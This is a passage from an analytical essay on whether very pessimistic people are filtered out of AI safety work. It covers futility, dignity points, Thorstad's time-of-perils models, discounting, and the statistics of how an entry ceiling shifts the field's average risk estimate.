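Another reply to futility is that only worlds with some hope matter, so pessimists should act as if they live in one. Yudkowsky rejects this, partly because people who reason this way tend to pile one improbable assumption on another. He also expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on the situation as it really looked, and so were ready when something unexpected helped. Some lucky surprise is much more likely than any particular hope coming true. He thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, because they take people and money from more sensible work and their inventors dismiss every objection on the grounds that if it's correct, everyone is dead anyway.

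A scheme that would help greatly if an unlikely assumption were true can still do more harm than good in expectation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scheme adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival if an assumption with a 1% probability is true. If the assumption is false, the scheme lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 points because it draws people away from other projects. The expected gain is 0.1 points and the expected loss is about 0.2, so the scheme lowers the chance of survival overall, although someone who considers only the case where the assumption is true would see a gain of ten points.

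Yudkowsky goes further and claims that in an untested field like this one, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance. He gives no data to support such a large discount, and it would be an argument against most research.

A narrower version of the advice withstands these objections. If a good outcome requires several things to go right, Forethought recommends that people working on one of them plan as though the others will go right too. A researcher whose alignment method is useful only if governments enforce it should design it on the assumption that they will. The researcher can choose projects this way without lowering their overall estimate of the risk.

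### Dignity points

Yudkowsky's answer is to change how people score their efforts. He proposes that humanity aim to "die with dignity", and he measures dignity by the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whether they go from 1:1 to 2:1 or from 1:1,000,000 to 2:1,000,000, even though in the second case the chance of survival rounds to 0% both before and after.

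Measuring success in dignity points solves the motivation problem by changing the goal from maximizing the chance of survival to maximizing its log-odds. Suppose one policy gives a certain 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives an even chance of either 0.1% or 1%. The second policy is better for humanity because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so a person trying to maximize dignity points would choose the first.

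The best defence of dignity points treats them as a short-run rule of thumb. A gambler who expects to make many more bets does well to think in fractions of their money, and people who expect many more chances to multiply the odds of survival can think in log-odds for the same reason. The goal is still to raise the probability of survival, and the points help people make progress while that probability is too low to notice. This makes sense if enough of those chances come to raise the probability substantially, but Yudkowsky tells his readers not to expect that.

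If people used the points to decide whether to join the field, the points would also justify joining when the risk is tiny. Work that shifts the log-odds by a given amount earns the same points whether the risk is 99.9%, 50% or one in a million. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million could earn a full bit by halving it. Few people would change careers for that, which suggests that most of them care about the probability rather than its logarithm.

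### Wanting to make a difference oneself

A person who wants to make a difference personally can think the work has a high expected value and still give up. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this desire from benevolence, the wish that the world should be better, whoever makes it so. The two usually recommend the same actions, but they recommend different ones when people dislike taking risks with their own contribution.

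In one of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but that her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. Giving to a health charity is far more likely to do some good, though much less of it. If Evie dislikes the risk of having achieved nothing, she gives to the health charity. Disliking risk to the world would not be a reason to choose that charity, and might even strengthen the case for preventing extinction. She could also justify giving to the health charity by ignoring tiny probabilities, but the tiny probability is that her money makes the difference, and extinction itself could be quite likely.

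Greaves and colleagues show that this attitude can lead people to choose worse prospects for the world. Suppose that, if somebody does nothing, the world has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 on a scale of goodness. Their first option is to add 10 either way, which gives an even chance of 20 or 10. Their second is to add nothing if the world is heading for 10 and 21 if it is heading for 0, which gives an even chance of 10 or 21. The second option is clearly better for the world, but it carries a 50% chance of making no difference, and a person who minds that enough will choose the first. Safety work resembles the second option because it achieves nothing in worlds that were going to be fine anyway.

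The problem gets worse when many people think alike. In another example from the paper, two people can each either save two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. If both people choose the certain option, they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both gamble, they save four lives and cause no harm, but one of them has to accept having saved nobody.

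AI safety could have the same structure on a larger scale. The person in the table who thinks success is just out of reach believes that each entrant lowers the risk by 100 in a million. On that estimate, a thousand entrants would lower it from 90% to 80%, although each would have a 99.99% chance of having changed nothing. If they all insist on a reasonable chance of being decisive, none of them joins, and the risk stays at 90%.

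Greaves and colleagues find a related conflict among people who dislike unknown probabilities. Trials show roughly what some health charities achieve, but the effect of most work on extinction risk is guesswork. The philosophers don't conclude that these people are behaving wrongly. They may want a meaningful life, which is reasonable but different from wanting the world to go well.

None of this creates a ceiling by itself. Even at a risk estimate of 50%, one person is very unlikely to be decisive, so a dislike of having made no difference discourages people across the whole range of estimates. People with very high estimates may be more discouraged for a different reason. Many people would be content to have taken part in a successful effort, even if their own work didn't decide the outcome. By their own estimates, the chance of that is 50% for someone who puts the risk at 50% but only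 1% for someone who puts it at 99%, even if their marginal impact is the same.

### Campaigning for a halt

Pessimists about alignment research can also change the kind of work they do. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that if there were clear evidence that alignment is extremely hard, an enforced pause in AI development would be the only rational course. It describes MIRI as shifting from mathematical research towards persuading people to pause, to gain time to solve the problem.

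Simple arithmetic supports moving from technical research to campaigning for a halt when the technical problem looks hopeless. Let a be the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, and h the chance that governments halt development before it becomes dangerous. If either would prevent catastrophe and the two are independent, the risk is (1−a)(1−h). Someone who puts a at 1% and h at 9% estimates the risk at about 90%, and each percentage point added to h lowers it by 0.99 points. Someone who agrees about h but puts a at 80% estimates the risk at about 18%, and each point added to h lowers it by only 0.2 points, so campaigning that raises h by the same amount is about five times as valuable by the first person's estimates.

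The formula overstates the value of campaigning in one respect. A temporary halt only provides more time, so if alignment is impossible, the halt has to be permanent. But political work can matter even when the technical problem is easy. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a guess of 10% for the chance that carelessness would still kill everyone in that case.

How hard it would be for campaigning to succeed is a separate question, and the answer is unknown. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and the extinction risk from superintelligence. That is fast progress for a small group. But lawmakers risk little by supporting a campaign, and a halt would have to bind companies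 in the United States and China.

A person who gives up on alignment research and joins such a campaign is still working on AI safety. A survey of only technical researchers would miss them, and its readers could wrongly conclude that they had lost hope when they had changed jobs.

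## Can high risk also shrink what there is to save?

Someone can expect safety work to help and still doubt that the help is worth much. If humanity survives advanced AI but faces an equally deadly danger in every century afterward, preventing the first catastrophe gives it only a little more time. That time gets shorter as the danger in each century increases.

Thorstad, who criticized Bostrom's arithmetic, develops this argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023) and concludes that, under many assumptions, higher risk weakens the case for reducing it.

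### The same danger every century

Thorstad starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction from any cause, and nothing after extinction has value. Humanity survives one century with probability 1−r, two with probability (1−r)², and so on, so the future is worth

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

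With a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and changes nothing later. The chance of extinction this century falls by f·r. Surviving the century gives humanity the century itself plus the future that follows, which together are worth v/r. The value of the work is therefore

f·r × v/r = f·v

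and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten times as many extinctions, on average, as halving a 2% risk, but each one it prevents saves a future only a tenth as long. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century.

If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a, its value is a·v/r. Removing a tenth of a point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%. On the log-odds assumption, one person's impact is proportional to r(1−r), so the value is d·v(1−r), which also falls as the risk rises. None of these versions gives an inverted U. If people joined the field on this reasoning alone, their risk estimates would either make no difference to who joined or deter the pessimists, and the field's average estimate could end up too low.

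Thorstad then considers cases where later centuries are worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and have better lives. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one under linear growth, 100 times under quadratic growth, and 1,000 times under cubic growth. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

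| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes safety work more valuable at every level of risk, but the gain is far larger when risk is low. With quadratic growth, the same proportional cut in risk is worth about 11,000 times as much at 0.2% per century as at 20%. Making the cut last longer doesn't help much at high risk either. Without growth, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five ninths of the value of one century.

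### A dangerous period that ends

Many people who worry about AI think the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few decades or centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose there are N dangerous centuries, each with risk r, and then a safe future of great value. Humanity reaches safety only by surviving all N, which has probability (1−r)^N. Cutting the first century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving that century by f·r, but the other N−1 centuries are as dangerous as before. The chance of reaching safety therefore rises by

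f·r(1−r)^(N−1)

The work also adds some value within the dangerous centuries, but never more than f·v.

As r increases, the first factor grows because there is more risk to remove, and the second shrinks because humanity is less likely to survive the later centuries. The slope of the expression is f(1−r)^(N−2)(1−Nr), which is zero at r = 1/N. The gain therefore peaks at a risk of 50% per century with two dangerous centuries, 20% with five and 10% with ten. The next table shows how many percentage points a 10% cut in the first century's risk adds to the chance of reaching safety.

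| Dangerous centuries | 1% risk per century | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

If the work cuts the risk in all N centuries, the gain is about N times as large and peaks at the same value of r. If the work shifts the log-odds, the gain is multiplied by another factor of 1−r, and the peak moves down to 1/(N+1).

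Thorstad illustrates the effect of N with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving, because they may then live a long life. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

In his model, then, lower risk doesn't always make the work more valuable. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum version of the argument, derived the same slope and applied it to Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next hundred years. At that level, higher risk makes the work more valuable as long as the dangerous period lasts less than 600 years.

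The r in these formulas is the risk in one century, while a person's risk estimate covers the whole dangerous period. If AI is the danger throughout, the overall estimate for N dangerous centuries is 1−(1−r)^N. At the peak, that comes to 75% for two centuries, 67% for five and 65% for ten, and it stays above 63% however many there are. So if work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, this kind of discouragement begins only at estimates well above 50%.

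Centuries are also a coarse unit for a technology that changes every few months. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in years and let the effects of the work fade. In one of his examples, the annual risk is 0.22% for a hundred years, or about 20% over the century, and then 0.01% until humanity ends in year 10,000. Halving the risk for just the first five years adds about 29 years of human life at today's level. If the annual risk stayed at 0.22%, it would add only about 2.5.

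### One danger, or several

With a single dangerous period, N is 1, the second factor disappears, and the gain is proportional to r up to 100%. Someone who thinks AI is the last great danger therefore has no reason to feel that a high risk reduces the value of what could be saved. They could still feel their work is futile, but only if they doubt it would change the outcome.

It therefore matters a great deal how many times humanity has to face the danger from AI. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, uses Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, which last as long as humanity is exposed to them, and transition risks, which it faces once. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. Rendall thinks superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, because the danger may not persist if humanity survives its arrival. One reason to expect this, according to a commenter in Thorstad's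 thread, is that if the first superhuman AI leaves humanity alive, it will still be there, with a head start, to match any hostile AI that comes later.

The opposite view is also plausible. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* of the paper expects AI systems to be able to escape human control in every century, for as long as they are much smarter than people. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since the world survived their arrival but still lives with the danger.

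Separate threats that arrive at the same time have the same effect as dangerous centuries. Let p be the risk from AI and q the combined risk from everything else, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If the two are independent, humanity survives with probability (1−p)(1−q), so reducing the AI risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by only 1−q points.

That factor depends on the risk from other threats (q), not on the risk from AI (p). If two people both put the risk from AI at 90%, but one puts the other threats at 10% and the other puts them at 90%, AI safety work keeps nine tenths of its benefit on the first view and one tenth on the second. The value of the work follows an inverted U as p rises only if people who are gloomier about AI are also gloomier about the other threats. When q equals p, for example, a fixed fractional cut in the AI risk has a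 value proportional to p(1−p), the same as with two dangerous centuries. If there are three other threats, each as likely as AI to end humanity, the peak moves from 50% to 25%.

So this argument should discourage people who expect disaster from many sources, but not those who fear only AI. Rendall thinks safe AI might protect humanity from the other threats, which would weaken the argument further.

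### Impatience

Economists make a related argument about discounting, which means valuing a future benefit less than a present one. One reason to discount is that nobody may be around to enjoy the benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the risk that an individual dies from the risk that humanity does. People who care about their descendants can make up for their own deaths by having children, who will enjoy the benefit instead. Having children can't make up for extinction, because the children would die too. If the population is constant and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, individual mortality doesn't affect the discount. A benefit t years away is then worth (1−M)^t times what the same benefit would be worth today, where M is what people believe the annual risk of extinction to be.

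If the annual risk of extinction was 0.1%, a benefit worth 100 today would be worth 95 if it came in 50 years. At 2% it would be worth 36, and at 5% it would be worth 8. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in preventing it.

This makes sense for a railway or a pension, which doesn't change the risk of extinction. Prevention, however, lowers that risk, M. In the model M is a constant that nobody can alter, but Growiec and Prettner concede in their discussion that the paradox disappears if people believe a particular measure would reduce the risk. Most people who consider working on AI safety believe something like that, so this exception is more relevant to them than the model's general result.

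How much the exception helps depends on how much of the risk the measure removes. The table continues the example of a benefit worth 100 that arrives in 50 years.

| Annual risk | Value today | Gain from removing the whole risk | Gain from cutting each year's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 36 | 64 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 8 | 92 | 2.3 |

If prevention would remove the whole risk, the most worried people have the most to gain from it, which is the reverse of the paradox. If it would remove only a tenth of each year's risk, the gain rises and then falls as the annual risk increases. The formula for dangerous centuries also works for years, so for fifty years of danger N is 50 and the gain peaks at an annual risk of about 2%. Even at 5%, the gain is more than four times what it is at 0.1%.

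### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction would be enormously valuable if humanity were living through a short time of perils, but he doubts that it is. He considers three reasons to expect lasting safety soon and finds them all too weak: humanity may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and people may settle other planets. A colony on Mars, for instance, would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

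He mentions only in a footnote that AI itself could end the dangerous period, saying that the subject needs more space than a paper allows. One commenter on Harris's summary objected that this possibility is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission, arguing that few people outside certain subcultures expect AI to solve everything permanently. The omission is defensible in a general paper about extinction, but it limits what the paper can tell someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, since the success of that work might be what ends the danger. Partial success would achieve much less. The second commenter calculated that an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk per century would lengthen the expected future only from four centuries to nine.

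Other critics reject the assumption that the risk stays constant. Rendall notes that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. That implies a plausible 90% chance of surviving one century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds much too low. Commenters in Thorstad's thread added that if humanity survives 79 more centuries, the risk was probably lower than people had feared, so the 80th century should be safer too.

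These critics are right about the length of the future. Suppose someone thinks the permanent risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The average is about 10%, and putting that into the simple model gives an expected future of nine centuries. The true expected future is about 500 centuries, nearly all of it from the 0.1% case.

It doesn't follow that safety work is worth more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both the dangerous case and the safe one, so it is worth a tenth of a century overall. A commenter in the same thread described the mistake as combining the risk reduction from worlds that are always dangerous with the long future from worlds that are always safe. Safety work is very valuable only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

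Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a small chance of living in such a world is enough to make reducing risk very valuable. By Thorstad's own figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Someone who gives that scenario a 1% probability should value the cut at 1.6 centuries or more, at least sixteen times its value in the simple model.

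Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that 1% may be far too high. The scenario requires the risk to be very high now, to fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million years. Most such detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another. If its probability were one in 100,000, the scenario would add less than 2% to the value in the simple model. Chappell answered in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration, and that the original paper had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive, which doesn't make the probability of such a period negligible.

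Chappell is right about that, so the dispute is over how likely it is that something secures humanity's long-term survival. Rendall would put the probability at 5% or 10%, though he calls this a subjective judgement. People who already think AI is a danger that humanity faces only once will probably put it higher. For them, Thorstad's argument only slightly reduces the value of AI safety work.

### Does anyone choose a career this way?

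Neither Thorstad nor Growiec and Prettner studied how people choose their work. Thorstad asks what reducing risk is worth to someone who counts the value of every future century. Growiec and Prettner suggest that impatience helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. But they also observe that governments act as if the risk were close to zero, which would lead to the same low spending even without impatience.

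Thorstad's reasoning applies to people who care about the distant future, but many potential entrants have more immediate concerns. Gowers wondered whether he could look his grandson in the face, a concern that doesn't depend on what might happen in 2300. For someone who counts only people alive today, the dangers of later centuries are irrelevant, and cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is higher. Thorstad says that his argument hardly affects work worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

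Impatience could affect more people, because it applies within a single lifetime. If the risk of extinction is 5% each year, humanity has a 77% chance of lasting through a five-year doctorate. If the annual risk is 20%, the chance is 33%. Someone who believed the 20% figure might reasonably skip the doctorate and look for work that could help this year. That would change their job within AI safety but wouldn't keep them out of the field.

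## How far does an upper limit on entry hold down the field's average estimate?

Very pessimistic people might stay out of AI safety because of futility, other dangers or impatience. The reason doesn't affect the field's average risk estimate, which depends only on how many potential entrants hold each estimate and how likely they are to join. If potential entrants resemble the AI researchers who have answered surveys, few put the risk above 90%, and losing them would lower the average only slightly. If people instead became gradually less likely to join as their estimates rose above 50%, the average would fall much more.

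### Weighting by the chance of joining

Let g(p) be the share of potential entrants whose estimate is p. Multiplying it by the entry curve e(p), and rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, gives the distribution of estimates in the field:

share inside = e(p)·g(p) / E[e(p)]

E stands for an average over all potential entrants, so E[e(p)] is the fraction of them who join.

Statisticians call the result a weighted distribution. In *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, Rao (1984) traces the idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher. Rao gave it a general form in the 1960s. One of his examples is a survey that asks schoolchildren how many children are in their families. A family with three children is three times as likely to appear in the survey as a family with one. If half of all families have one child and half have three, the average family has 2 children, but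 the children's answers average 2.5.

Another of his examples resembles an upper limit on entry. Researchers who dug up skulls from ancient graves in Africa could measure the capacity only of the unbroken ones. They estimated the capacity of the broken skulls from their other dimensions, and in at least two collections it was larger on average than that of the intact ones. Large skulls had apparently broken more often, so the average for intact skulls was too low. Pessimists who stay out of AI safety would lower the field's average risk estimate in the same way.

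The entry curve affects the field's average estimate only through its relative heights. If everybody became half as likely to join, the field would shrink by half and its average estimate would stay the same.

The entry curve can also combine several steps. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) shows that weighting a distribution by two factors in turn, in either order, is the same as weighting it once by their product. If the chance of becoming interested in AI safety is proportional to p, and the chance that an interested person still sees some hope is proportional to 1−p, then entry is proportional to p(1−p). The logistic model of marginal impact produced the same curve when people's thresholds were spread evenly.

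The weighting rule also gives a formula for the selection bias:

selection bias = Cov(e(p), p) / E[e(p)]

Cov is the covariance. It is positive if people with higher estimates tend to be more likely to join, in which case the field's average is too high, and negative if they tend to be less likely to join, in which case the average is too low.

If the chance of entering the field always rises with a person's risk estimate, selection can only raise the field's average. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) explains that when the selection weight always rises, so does the ratio of the selected distribution to the original one. The share of people above any given risk estimate is then at least as large in the field as among potential entrants. If the chance of entry follows an inverted U, the ratio rises and then falls,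 and the average can move either way.

### A case with exact answers

The Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation easy. It has two parameters, α and β. The share of people whose estimate is p is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1), and the mean estimate is α/(α+β). Beta(1,4), for example, has a mean of 20%, with most people at low estimates and very few near 100%.

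If the chance of joining is proportional to p^a·(1−p)^b, the exponents simply add up, and the people who join follow Beta(α+a, β+b). Rao's list of standard distributions includes the case where a is 1 and b is 0. The mean inside the field is

(α+a) / (α+β+a+b)

This is a weighted average of the population's mean, with weight α+β, and the peak of the entry curve at a/(a+b), with weight a+b. The field's mean always lies between the two. With larger exponents a and b, entry is more concentrated among people whose estimates are near the peak, which pulls the field's mean closer to it.

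The table starts from a Beta(1,4) distribution of risk estimates p and gives the mean estimate inside the field when entry is one-sided, proportional to p^n, and when it follows an inverted U, proportional to p^n·(1−p)^n.

| n | One-sided entry | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (estimates don't affect entry) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 43% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 84% | 47% |

With n at 1, the discouragement of pessimists cancels 5 of the 13 points that one-sided entry would add to the mean. With n at 5, it cancels 20 of 40. One-sided entry can push the mean arbitrarily close to 100%, while the inverted U keeps it at or below 50%. But selection is already very strong at an n of 5, which under one-sided entry makes somebody at 50% thirty-two times as likely to join as somebody at 25%.

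### When the field is less worried than its population

The same inverted U lowers the average if most potential entrants are already pessimists. Beta(4,1), the mirror image of the previous population, has a mean of 80%. If entry is proportional to p(1−p), the field's estimates follow Beta(5,2), whose mean is 71%, about 9 points below the population's. One-sided entry proportional to p would raise the mean to 83%.

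If the population's estimates follow a Beta distribution, the field's average is too high when the entry curve peaks above the population's mean and too low when it peaks below. Surveyed AI researchers have a mean estimate of about 16%, so a curve that peaks at 50% would make the average too high in a field drawn from them. For the average to be too low, the curve would have to peak below 16%, and it is hard to believe that people who put the risk at 30% would already find the work less attractive than people who put it at 15%.

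The test can fail for populations whose estimates are distributed differently. If nine of ten potential entrants put the risk at 30% and one puts it at 99%, their mean is 37%, well below the 50% at which p(1−p) peaks. But the person at 99% is only about a twentieth as likely to join as each of the others, so the field's expected composition has a mean of just over 30%, which is further from the peak. If the tenth person were at 70% instead, they would be as likely to join as each of the others, and there would be no bias.

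An inverted U could make the field's average risk estimate lower than the average among potential entrants, even if the typical potential entrant is fairly optimistic. That requires a cluster of people with estimates close to 100% and few with estimates between 50% and 70% to balance them.

### What AI researchers' estimates imply

The largest set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the spread of the researchers' answers and compares them with those of AI models. The researchers' median was 5%, the mean 16.2% and the standard deviation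 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one in twenty researchers gave an estimate above 70%.

The surveyed researchers disagree much more than the people in the Beta(1,4) example, whose standard deviation is 16 points, and selection has a larger effect when people disagree more. If entry is proportional to p, the field's mean equals the population's mean plus the population's variance divided by that mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the surveyed researchers, that is 16.2% + 32.7%, or 49%.

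The effect of an inverted U does depend on the shape of the distribution of estimates. A Beta distribution with the survey's mean and standard deviation has α of about 0.25 and β of about 1.31. It fits surprisingly well. Its median is just under 5%, and it puts 5% of people above 70% and 1% above 90%. The last two rows of the table use this distribution.

| Who joins | Mean inside the field |
|---|---|
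| Everyone | 16% |
| People in proportion to p | 49% |
| People in proportion to p, but nobody above 90% | 46% |
| People in proportion to p(1−p) | 35% |

Excluding everyone with an estimate above 90% lowers the field's mean by only 3 points, because few people have estimates that high. The p(1−p) curve lowers it by 14 points. Under that curve, somebody at 80% is less likely to join than somebody at 50%, whereas they would be more likely to join if entry were proportional to p. Many more people are at 60–90% than above 90%, so mildly discouraging the 60–90% group lowers the field's average more than excluding everyone above 90%.

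These numbers come from a model of who might join, based on one survey. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is itself a form of selection. They looked for signs that participants had unusual opinions and found none that would change the results much. The mean estimate also depends on how the question is worded. When they asked all participants to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, the mean probability of an extremely bad one, such as extinction, was 9%. Every number in the table depends on whether the starting mean is 9% or 16%.

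### The same calculation in log-odds

Log-odds separate very high estimates better than percentages do. Suppose the log-odds L of potential entrants follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the entry curve is a bell with its peak at m and a width of w:

e(L) ∝ exp(−(L−m)²/(2w²))

Multiplying the two bells gives another bell, and the field's mean log-odds are

μ + (m−μ)·σ²/(σ²+w²)

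The fraction σ²/(σ²+w²) is always below 1, so selection moves the mean towards the peak but never past it. The shift ranges from nearly all the way to the peak when the entry curve is narrow to hardly any when it is wide.

We can centre the population on 5%, which has log-odds of −2.94, and set σ to 2.3, so that about one person in twenty is above 70%, as in the survey. If the entry curve peaks at 50%, the shift in log-odds can't exceed 2.94. A curve with a width of 5 moves the median from 5% to 8%, a width of 2.3 moves it to 19%, and a width of 1 moves it to 39%. The mean percentages would be different, because converting log-odds back to percentages preserves only the median.

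The limit holds whenever each curve is symmetric on the log-odds scale and falls steadily on both sides of its peak, even if it isn't exactly normal. The p(1−p) curve is symmetric on this scale, although it falls more slowly than a normal curve at extreme estimates.

One-sided entry has no such limit. If the chance of joining is proportional to e^(kL), the mean log-odds become

μ + kσ²

and the shift grows without end as k increases. With k at 0.5, somebody at 90% is nine times as likely to join as somebody at 10%, and the field's median is 43%. With k at 1, the chance of joining is proportional to the odds of catastrophe, and the median is 91%.

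Nobody's chance of joining can exceed 100%, so a real entry curve can't keep rising exponentially and has to level off somewhere. In the exponential model with k at 1, someone whose risk estimate is 99% is eleven times as likely to join as someone whose estimate is 90%, and it is hard to see why the extra worry would matter that much. A curve that rises and then levels off is a more plausible rival to the inverted U than the exponential curve is, and it would produce a smaller bias.

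### A strict floor and a strict ceiling

In the simplest version of the entry model, everybody between the floor and the ceiling joins and nobody else does. Measure both limits in log-odds, as a number of standard deviations from the population's mean, and call them A for the floor and B for the ceiling. If φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left, the mean inside the field is

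μ + σ·(φ(A) − φ(B)) / (Φ(B) − Φ(A))

Without a ceiling, φ(B) is 0 and Φ(B) is 1.

In the next table, the floor is half a standard deviation above the population's mean. For the population centred on 5%, that is an estimate of 14%. The second column converts the ceilings to estimates for that population in the same way.

| Ceiling, in standard deviations above the population's mean | Ceiling as a risk estimate | Share of the people above the floor whom it excludes | Shift in the mean, in standard deviations |
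|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.4% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 84% | 7% | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 22% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 34% | 51% | 0.73 |

An upper limit of 98% barely lowers the field's average estimate. Even a limit of 62%, which would exclude more than a fifth of the people who would otherwise join, leaves four fifths of the bias.

The floor is above the population's mean, so everyone who joins has an estimate above the mean, and no ceiling could remove all of the upward bias. A ceiling can cancel or reverse the bias only if the floor is below the mean. With a normal population, the field's average is too high if the floor is closer to the mean than the ceiling is, and too low if the ceiling is closer. When the floor and ceiling are equally far below and above 50%, as in the logistic model, the floor is closer whenever the population's centre is below 50%.

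We can also work out a ceiling's effect without assuming any particular distribution. Let r be the share of would-be entrants who are above the ceiling, x their average estimate, and y the average the field would have without a ceiling. The ceiling then lowers the field's average by

r(x − y)/(1 − r)

A ceiling lowers the field's mean estimate a lot if many people are above it or if their estimates are far higher than everyone else's. In the earlier example of nine people, the ceiling lowered the mean by nearly 8 points because the one person it excluded would otherwise have been one of only seven in the field.

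The surveyed researchers are less evenly spread. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of them put the risk at about 10% or more. Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the 47% must average between 28% and 35% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. If they average 32%, a floor at 10% would double the field's average from 16%.

A ceiling at 90% would exclude about 1% of the researchers, or just over 2% of those above the floor, and lower the average by about 1.5 points. A ceiling at 70% would exclude about 11% of those above the floor and lower the average by about 6 points. So a ceiling would have to be well below 90% to offset much of the floor's effect on the average.

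### Which people count as potential entrants

All of these results would change if potential entrants were much more worried than the average AI researcher. Many people who consider a career in AI safety have already read about the danger, talked about it with friends or gone to a lecture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to one such event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, and that their median answer was in the 40–60% band.

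That mean is close to the 49% we would get if the surveyed researchers joined in proportion to their estimates, but the two groups differ in too many ways for the match to mean much. The audience weren't AI researchers, they answered more than two years later, and their question added the word "unimpeded", which may have led some to imagine no further safety work. Their answers do show that choosing to attend, together with these other differences, can separate a group's average from the researchers' by more than 30 points.

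If potential entrants are like that audience, an entry curve that peaks at 50% would probably leave their average estimate about the same. An upper limit on entry could also matter much more, since many more people might have estimates above it.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the sign of the bias. Suppose the population's estimates, p, again follow Beta(1,4), with a mean of 20%. If people attend an event in proportion to p, the audience's mean is 33%. If members of the audience then join the field in proportion to 1−p, because the more worried among them see less hope, the field's mean is 29%. That is 9 points above the population's mean and 5 points below the audience's. An organiser who knows only people from such events and reports that the gloomiest ones leave, and an outsider who complains that the field is more worried than everyone else, could both be right.

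### Selection bias and error

None of this tells us whether the field's average is close to the true risk. By the true risk we can mean the probability that a careful person would give if they had all the available evidence. The field's error is then the sum of two parts:

field's average − true risk = (population's average − true risk) + selection bias

An upward selection bias can improve the field's estimate if the population's average is too low. When the population's mean is 20% and the field's is 29%, selection increases the error from 15 points to 24 if the true risk is 5%, but reduces it from 20 points to 11 if the true risk is 40%. The field's mean is closer to the true risk than the population's whenever the true risk is above about 24%.

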